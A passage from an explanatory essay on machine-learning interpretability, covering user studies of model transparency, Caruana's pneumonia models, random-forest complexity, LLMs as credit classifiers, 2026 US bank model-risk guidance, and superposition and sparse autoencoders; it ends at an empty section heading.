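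If intermediate concepts add as much difficulty in other models, deep networks would be very hard to follow, because they consist almost entirely of such concepts. But this is a guess, because the longest rule sets in the experiment had only ten lines.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

People often want to understand a model so they can tell when not to trust it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people do this. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one.

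Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers made sure the two models predicted the same price for all but one of the apartments, so for those apartments the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

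In the first experiment, four fifths of the 1,250 participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The rest had no model and only gave estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and would price it far too high. Anyone who noticed the problem should have estimated a much lower price than the model did.

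| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, two inputs | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Open model, eight inputs | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Hidden model, two inputs | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Hidden model, eight inputs | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Eight inputs were already too many for lay people, far fewer than the thousands in the linear models Lipton warned about. This may be partly because the total number of rooms had a negative weight, which a reader could easily take for a mistake. The negative weight made up for the overlap between that input and the numbers of bedrooms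 and bathrooms.

For the odd apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who couldn't, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes. One is information overload, in which the weights on the screen distract people from unusual facts about the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who understood the model well had guessed that it would predict a high price, so they had a high number to anchor on.

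In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they saw any model, and they could see these estimates when they later revised them. Seeing the weights no longer made people worse at catching the mistake. This fits both explanations, because participants had already looked carefully at each apartment and had a different number to anchor on.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, left out the guessing step. Half of the participants saw a message that the three-bathroom apartment might be an outlier. Without the message, the average estimate for the apartment was $1.43 million among people who saw the weights and $1.32 million among those who didn't. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups. So the difference doesn't require people to anchor on their own guesses, and directing their attention to the apartment removes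 it.

The evidence that attention matters is good, but the evidence for overload in particular is weaker. The model in the fourth experiment had only two inputs, which is little information to cause overload. In the first two experiments, the people who saw eight weights had the most on their screens, yet those who saw two weights gave the highest estimates for the odd apartment. Anchoring may explain that, since the people who saw two weights were also the best at guessing the model's prediction. Or a visible formula may give people a reason to accept its result, and the warning may have made them doubt that reason. The researchers didn't record how participants reasoned, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

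Seeing a model's weights can make its faults easier to find. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's weights, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They understood regression weights and were looking for faults, whereas the participants were lay people pricing one apartment after another. A developer's position is more like the researchers'.

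### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to testing developers. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, and built versions of these problems into an exercise based on American census data. They then watched eleven data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person had earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

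Six of the eleven participants used an additive model, whose charts show the exact curve for each input. The other five used a large collection of decision trees and SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model's predictions jumped at exactly 38.

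Four of the eleven participants noticed that something was wrong with the ages. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

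Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience of machine learning. Participants with the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP. The researchers showed 97 participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion, and they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model highly for readiness. One participant found it natural that the rearranged charts linked high income to a college education, a full-time job and marriage. More experienced data scientists were less likely to be misled.

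The additive model's chart for age correctly showed that the model predicted higher incomes at 38. Participants could read the chart and still fail to ask whether the jump made sense, so the exercise tested their judgement of a model and its data more than their ability to follow what the model computes. They also hadn't built the model. A developer who had filled in missing ages with the average would have known where the jump came from. Developers have sometimes found faults of this kind by inspecting a model, as with one that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients.

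### Predicting a language model's answers

Nobody can compute a large language model's output by hand, so researchers test whether people can predict it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered input.

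In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the second version with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They altered each of 50 yes-or-no questions in seven ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants saw the original question and a "robot's" answer to it, then predicted the robot's answer to the altered question. They were told not to give their own opinion. In a second phase, they also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which made their predictions more accurate.

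Hong and Roth used two other language models as judges in the same task, with explanations from GPT-4 and two further models. The weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points. The stronger judge improved by about 15, because it was already better at predicting without help. Chains of thought, which a model writes before its answer, helped about as much as justifications written afterwards. If explanations helped by revealing how the model reached its answer, one might have expected the chains of thought to help more.

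Earlier research has found that such explanations often don't match the process behind the answer, but they can still help people predict other answers. If GPT-4 mentions a cheetah's top speed, a reader can better predict its answer about the sports car, whether or not GPT-4 used that speed to reach its first answer. When a model is usually right, readers who know the correct answer also have a good chance of predicting the model's answer without understanding anything about the model. Slack and colleagues prevented this by labeling their inputs with meaningless letters, but it is hard to prevent with questions about the world.

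Some researchers replace the human participants with a machine. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one model learns to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations. This is much cheaper than an experiment with people. It can show that the explanations contain useful information, but a person might not be able to use it.

Even a person who predicts well may lack other kinds of understanding. In the experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted which of two classes an AI system would choose, and also had to state the rule they thought it was following. The paper treats prediction as a minimal requirement for understanding and as one of several abilities that make it up. The loan officer can state the rule her scorecard follows, but someone might predict GPT-4's answers about cheetahs quite reliably without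 being able to state a rule for them.

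## Simple and complex models compared on the same task

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a readable model trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One of the model's charts showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

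In the mid-1990s, a large project compared several methods for predicting which patients would die, and neural networks were the most accurate. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On one dataset, the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression reached 0.77. On another, the networks led by about 0.02.

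Another method in the comparison learned a set of rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The models' inputs included asthma but not the treatment it led to.

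The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they held the networks back because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got prompt and intensive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but correcting it only meant changing one weight.

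A developer can test a neural network one input at a time, for example by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues used has 46 inputs, so she could check every input this way in an afternoon. But a neural network can also learn effects that appear only when certain inputs occur together, and 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, so she would have to know which combinations to test.

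### What the charts showed

The 2015 model is an additive model. It works like the loan score, except that a curve replaces each weight:

log-odds of death = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Most terms depend on a single input, so a line chart can show each one. The term for age, for example, rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and older. Caruana and colleagues added terms for ten pairs of inputs to improve accuracy, and heat maps can show these. The whole model fits on 56 charts.

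They trained it on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. They also trained a version to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a much larger problem. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
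| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and are much harder to read. The additive model with pairs beat both of them on pneumonia and practically tied with the better one on readmission. The neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, so the additive model performed about as well as they did.

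A developer can repair the asthma term by deleting its chart or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This seems safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because inputs that tend to go with asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect in the retrained model.

The charts also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. In AAAS's talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning method had not produced rules about them. This supports the decision not to use the networks. It also means that reading one model gives an incomplete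 picture of what another has learned from the same data.

Some charts made sense only to someone who knew how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate chart showed high risk at very low and very high rates, and hardly any change in risk between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

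Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, while a doctor deciding on that care needs to know the risk without it. The chart showed the pattern, but people still had to know about intensive care to see why it was dangerous.

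### Counting the rules in a forest

Random forests and boosted trees are classical in the sense that they have no layers of learned intermediate quantities. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones. A person can read any single tree in either kind of model, but that doesn't make the whole model readable.

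In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed decision complexity as a measure for comparing different types of model. It is the smallest number of parameters a trained model needs to make a prediction for a new case. They count the splits and leaves in a tree, the total across all the trees in a forest, the inputs to a regression, and the connections in a neural network. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar old ones, needs all of its training data.

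The table gives their figures for models that use six inputs to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It also includes their own judgement of how easily a person could simulate each model. The data come from the records behind a well-known study of COMPAS.

| Model | Decision complexity | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | Medium-high |
| Tree with two levels of splits | 7 | High |
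| Tree with three levels of splits | 15 | High |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 700 | Low |
| Single tree, grown with few limits | 779 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | Medium-low |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | Low |

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "under 25, and more than two earlier offences, so likely to reoffend". A tree that splits in two each time has one more leaf than it has splits, so the 59,126 splits and leaves in the 100 trees make about 29,600 rules. That is more than six rules for each of the 4,629 people in the training data. A forest of 500 such trees would have about 148,000 rules. Each prediction uses only one rule from each tree, but a reader would still have to combine 100 rules that overlap and often disagree.

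The measure is useful for showing how large a forest is, but it has problems as a measure of readability. The neural network scores lower than the single large tree, although Jo and colleagues consider the tree easier to simulate. Their count for trees also doesn't fit their definition. A case going through a three-level tree passes through three splits and one leaf, so its prediction needs only four of the fifteen parts. Lipton noticed this difference between the size of a tree and the length of one path through it. The differences in scale are still informative. By the same count, the smallest GPT-2 would score around 124 million, about two thousand times as much as the forest.

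### Whether readable models are less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than a complex one, and calls the common belief in a necessary trade-off a myth. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or income. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods and much simpler ones once someone has prepared the inputs well.

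Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data or in their own assumptions, and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models they found were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. A benchmark that gives every method the same finished table can't measure this advantage, because it leaves out the step of correcting and reprocessing the data.

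The pneumonia and readmission results fit Rudin's claim if the additive model counts as the readable one. They fit it less well for logistic regression, which she names among the simpler methods. It trailed the boosted trees by about 0.03 on readmission and the neural networks by 0.09 on one of the datasets from the 1990s. So it seems that some readable model can often match the opaque ones, but it may have to be fairly sophisticated. The readmission data also had thousands of inputs. Caruana and colleagues call the resulting model intelligible, and a reader can look up the terms that matter most for a given patient, but few people would read thousands of charts.

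Jo and colleagues found that their readable trees, with at most three levels of splits, were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. They compared the models at equal levels of disparity, meaning the difference in outcomes between groups defined by race, sex or age, so the figure is hard to apply to ordinary prediction. The trees were also at a disadvantage in training because the researchers searched for the best possible tree of a given depth. This took so much computation that many searches for three-level trees hit a three-hour limit, and for one dataset they used only 2,700 of about 22,600 training records. However, their method regularly found trees with almost no disparity, which the complex models rarely achieved.

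Deep networks have no obvious advantage on tabular data either. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that boosted trees often do better than deep learning on such data. Classical methods also beat large language models in two of the studies it reviews, one on deaths from COVID-19 and one on clinical prediction. These two results don't establish how well networks designed specifically for tabular data would do. The best model in such comparisons is often a large collection of boosted trees, which is hard to read, so the comparisons are stronger evidence for using classical models than for using readable ones.

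### Explanations added afterwards

Rudin also objects to keeping a more accurate opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation, by which she means a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. She argues that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the original and could be used instead. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a user can't tell which ones.

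An explanation that always gives the same output as the original model may still be wrong about the reason for that output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that someone will be arrested because they are black. That rule would mislead a judge or a defendant, because the original model did not use race. Rudin suggests calling such explanations summaries of predictions.

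Explanations may also leave out too much to be useful. In Rudin's example of saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, since both highlight the edges of the dog. The maps show which part of the image affects the output but not what the network does with it.

Her argument is strong against explanatory models that approximate another model, but some explanations of an opaque model can be exactly true. If changing two inputs reverses a decision, anyone can confirm it by running the model again. The guarantees that Barceló and colleagues studied can also be confirmed in principle, though checking them may take far too long. These statements are faithful without being copies of the model because each covers only one decision, so they leave the rest of the model unexplained, including any pattern like the one involving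 asthma.

### Where no readable model competes

Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black-box model, and cites her work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Most of that work involves predicting a single number or category from a fixed set of inputs. Writing a letter or answering a question about a contract doesn't fit that description, and no interpretable model does either task well.

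A word-pair model's table of counts becomes unmanageably large when the model is extended to longer contexts. To connect "computer" with "crashed" in Jurafsky's example, the model would need counts for sequences of fifteen words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^60 such sequences, and nearly all of them would be missing from any collection of text. A transformer can handle sequences that were not in its training data because it calculates with learned quantities, which nobody has named.

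Developers can try to make these quantities easier to read. Rudin believes that in computer vision, where deep networks are far ahead, developers can build some forms of interpretability into the network without losing accuracy. For language, OpenAI has trained small transformers with most of their weights held at zero, which makes their calculations easier to trace but the models less capable. A more modest approach is to make only the last step readable. AlMarri and colleagues mention earlier work that combines a language model with logistic regression to classify text from few examples. Developers can then read the regression's weights, but the quantities it weighs may still come from a network that nobody can follow.

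However, a bank may not need a single model for everything. It can decide on a loan with a scorecard and draft the letter with a language model, so it need not let an opaque model make the decision just because only opaque models write good letters. Their ability to handle text becomes relevant to the decision when the evidence is itself text, or when the bank finds it convenient to give the whole application to a language model.

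### Language models and boosted trees on the same loans

AlMarri and colleagues tested how well that last option works. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, made between 2007 and 2016, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid it. Every model received the same 21 facts about a loan and estimated the probability of repayment.

The classical model was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the loans and tested it on the rest. The language models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, small models from 2024 with seven to nine billion weights each. The researchers gave them no training on the loans and no examples, only a prompt with the facts and instructions to give a probability and a brief explanation.

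| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.61 |

Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. As expected, the model trained on over 300,000 loans did better than models that had seen none. Gemma came surprisingly close, but a bank with its own records would have little reason to prefer it.

AlMarri and colleagues describe LightGBM as a transparent and interpretable baseline. Their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 leaves each, or 630,000 rules, although training could stop earlier. They used the same post-hoc method to find out which inputs LightGBM and the language models relied on. None of the four models was readable the way the loan score is.

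The method was SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the difference between a model's output for one case and its output for typical cases. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of repayment for a typical loan and 50% for a loan with a poor grade and a high debt ratio. Changing only the grade of the typical loan lowers the prediction to 70%, and changing only the debt ratio lowers it to 76%. If the grade changes first, it accounts for 10 points and the debt ratio for the other 20. If the debt ratio changes first, it accounts for 4 points and the grade for 26. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the grade gets 18 points and the debt ratio gets 12, which add up to the full difference of 30.

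With 21 inputs there are about 5 × 10^19 possible orders, too many to try them all, so AlMarri and colleagues used a sample of four random orders and five typical loans. This took about 440 runs of the model for each loan they explained. They explained 250 loans per model and compared the importance of the inputs. Some of their results are below. A higher number means the input affected the predictions more.

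| Input | LightGBM | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

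The most important input was the sub-grade for LightGBM and the grade for all three language models. The models may be using nearly the same information, because a sub-grade such as B3 includes the grade B. They differed more clearly on the length of the loan, which was LightGBM's third most important input but had almost no importance for the language models.

SHAP handles overlapping inputs like these poorly. If it changes a loan's grade but not its sub-grade, it can produce a loan with grade A and sub-grade G5, which can't exist. The scores then partly reflect how a model responds to contradictory applications. This is one case of the problem with unrealistic inputs that Amir and colleagues analysed.

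The interest rate also affected the models' predictions differently. In all three language models, a higher rate lowered the predicted chance of repayment, as most people would expect. In LightGBM, the classical model, a higher rate raised it. This may be because lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so the rate has a different meaning once the model has taken the sub-grade into account. The negative weight for the number of rooms in the apartment experiment had a similar cause.

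AlMarri and colleagues then compared the language models' stated reasons with the SHAP results. In a separate prompt, they named an input and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They discuss the answers for two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three models' answers were that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP results matched this for Llama and Qwen, but showed that high ratios raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment. For the sub-grade, the answers matched the SHAP results for all three models.

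According to the paper's abstract, the models' explanations often fail to align with SHAP, but these six comparisons contained one clear mismatch. The prompt also didn't ask a model about its own predictions. "Negative" is a sensible answer to a general question about debt and loans, and Gemma could have based it on what its training text contained about lending, regardless of how it used the number in an actual application. Because such an answer may not reflect how the model used the number, a bank still has good reason not to give it to applicants as the reason for a refusal. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often stated and measured reasons differ.

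### The 2026 guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators in the United States replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which issued the guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance discusses how banks should develop, test, monitor and govern their models. It isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

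It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies did not say that nobody understands generative models well enough to manage their risks. If they had excluded models for being opaque, they would also have had to exclude large collections of boosted trees and deep networks that predict defaults, which fit the definition of a model just as a scorecard does.

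Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) also attributes the exclusion to the speed of progress, which makes definitive guidance impractical, and reminds banks that they still have to deal with the risks. According to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, along with privacy, cybersecurity and the difficulty of validation.

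In the April bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In June, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

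The OCC has meanwhile gone further on its own, publishing a framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence following an executive order (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, while the existing guidance continues to cover other models. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. How closely a bank should control a system depends on the harm the system could do, so a simple program that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. In an example of how a bank might rate its systems, one of several factors is explainability, judged by whether someone can trace an output to a reason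 that would satisfy the bank's legal duties, such as the duty to tell applicants why it refused them credit.

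## Studies of what single neurons and features represent

A lender can explain a scorecard's output because each weight belongs to one named input. The closest equivalent in a deep network would be a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing, such as dog snouts or the colour red. If every neuron were like that, a developer could label them all and understand the network part by part, a property Lipton called decomposability. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers run thousands of images or texts through the network, record the neuron's output for each, and look for something common to the inputs that produced the highest outputs.

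Researchers found some neurons in image models that each represent a single concept. They also found neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, which responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others made it a textbook example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that mixes unrelated concepts. A high output from this neuron means that the image probably contains a cat or a car, and a developer has to look elsewhere in the network to find out which.

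Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In one small model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, though other researchers have found clear examples.

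### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for mixed neurons has been the superposition hypothesis. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. Researchers call these patterns features. (In a classical model, the same word means a named input.)

Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and it has to represent three concepts. If we plot A's output horizontally and B's vertically, each concept can be an arrow of length 1 from the origin. The arrows are farthest apart when they are at 120 degrees to each other.

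| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's output by the concept's table entry for that neuron and adding the two products. If the input contains only a cat, the neurons output 1 and 0, and the sums are 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for both "car" and "poetry". The −0.5 is the overlap between any two of the arrows (the cosine of 120 degrees). A curve that replaces negative numbers with zero, like the one in a transformer's MLP, turns both −0.5s into 0, so the network recovers the right answer exactly.

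The scheme fails when concepts occur together. When a cat and a car are both present, the neurons output 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each concept is 0.5, half its true strength. When all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel out and both neurons output zero, just as they would if none were present.

How much this interference matters depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. The network could avoid all interference by giving each neuron one concept and dropping the third, but it would then miss that concept in 1% of inputs, more than thirty times as often. If each concept appears in half of all inputs, sharing neurons loses this advantage, because two or more concepts appear together as often as the dropped concept would be missed. According to Astral Codex Ten's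 *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which explains this research to lay readers, small experimental networks start to pack in extra concepts once the concepts are rare.

Two neurons can also represent five concepts as directions spaced 72 degrees apart, but then each concept produces a false reading of 0.31 for both of its neighbours even when it occurs alone, so the network would have to ignore weak readings. Real networks have far more dimensions. In the lists of 768 numbers that the smallest GPT-2 uses, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a great many concepts can share the space with little interference, as long as few of them are active at once.

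Superposition would explain neurons like 4e:55. In the table, neuron A responds to all three concepts, and neuron B is positive for cars and negative for poetry, so neither represents a single concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature. But if the two neurons stored only cats and cars, as arrows along the two diagonals of the page, neuron A would still output 0.71 for either one, even though there would be as many neurons as concepts. Finding mixed neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition, a limitation that became important in 2026.

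### Looking for directions instead of neurons

If concepts are directions, researchers can look for the directions and ignore the neurons. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which Mint's *Researchers are figuring out how large language models work* describes as a second, smaller neural network trained on the activity of the language model. It takes the list of numbers that the model holds for a token at some point in its calculation, and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the original list by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training reduces this quantity:

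squared error of the rebuilt list + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with the right three directions could rebuild the activity for a lone cat as 1 × cat or as 1.5 × cat + 0.5 × car + 0.5 × poetry. Both give the same point because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is 1λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first. In a real model, the penalty leaves most features at zero for any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

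The method worked well on very small language models in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic reported finding millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes the best-known feature, which represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This was better evidence than a list of matching texts because it showed that the feature affected what the model wrote. Anthropic acknowledged that a map of features doesn't explain all of a model's calculations.

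The penalty for using features can also lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong ones. Suppose cats and cars often appear together. Rebuilding their combined activity, 0.5 and 0.87, from the two separate features carries a penalty of 2λ. A single extra feature pointing in that combined direction would rebuild it equally well with a penalty of only λ. An autoencoder with spare features could therefore reduce its penalty by adding a "cat with car" feature, even if the network itself used only the separate concepts. The features it finds thus depend partly on how many it may have and on the data.

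### Tests that sparse autoencoders did badly on

By 2024 and 2025, confidence in the method had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and how features were vaguer than their names suggested. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Claflin writes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to remove polysemanticity, even when they rebuild a model's activity accurately. He suspects that the method, by assuming a model's activity is a simple sum of features, leaves out how features interact.

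It is easy to overrate how well an autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity. A common test replaces the activity with the rebuilt version and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text. It uses the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the rebuilt activity, and rises to 10.0 with the layer's activity deleted. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95% of the loss. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objects that a given rise matters much more when the loss is low, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. He adds that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even nine tenths, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

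In another test, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These transformers have learned nothing, so a method meant to reveal what a model learned in training should find little in them. But the features scored about as well on the usual summary measures as features from trained models. For one of these measures, a language model writes a description of each feature, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

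A random network receives the same embedding every time the word "cat" appears, so its later activity contains some trace of "cat" that an autoencoder can pick out. A feature that responds to a single word may therefore reflect only the input text, not anything the network learned. The researchers suggested that text may already have many overlapping concepts, which a random network largely preserves. They found that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual scores often didn't show which autoencoders had found them. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* accepts the results as valid and attributes them partly to the automated labelling. If that is right, the results would count somewhat less against the autoencoders, but they would also cast doubt on the labels that people had relied on to judge them.

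Sparse autoencoders also had little success in practical work such as detecting lies. According to Astral Codex Ten, they generally failed to beat simpler methods such as linear probes. To build a probe for cats, a researcher averages the model's activity over many texts about cats and uses the direction of that average as a detector. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

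### The cat-and-car neuron reread

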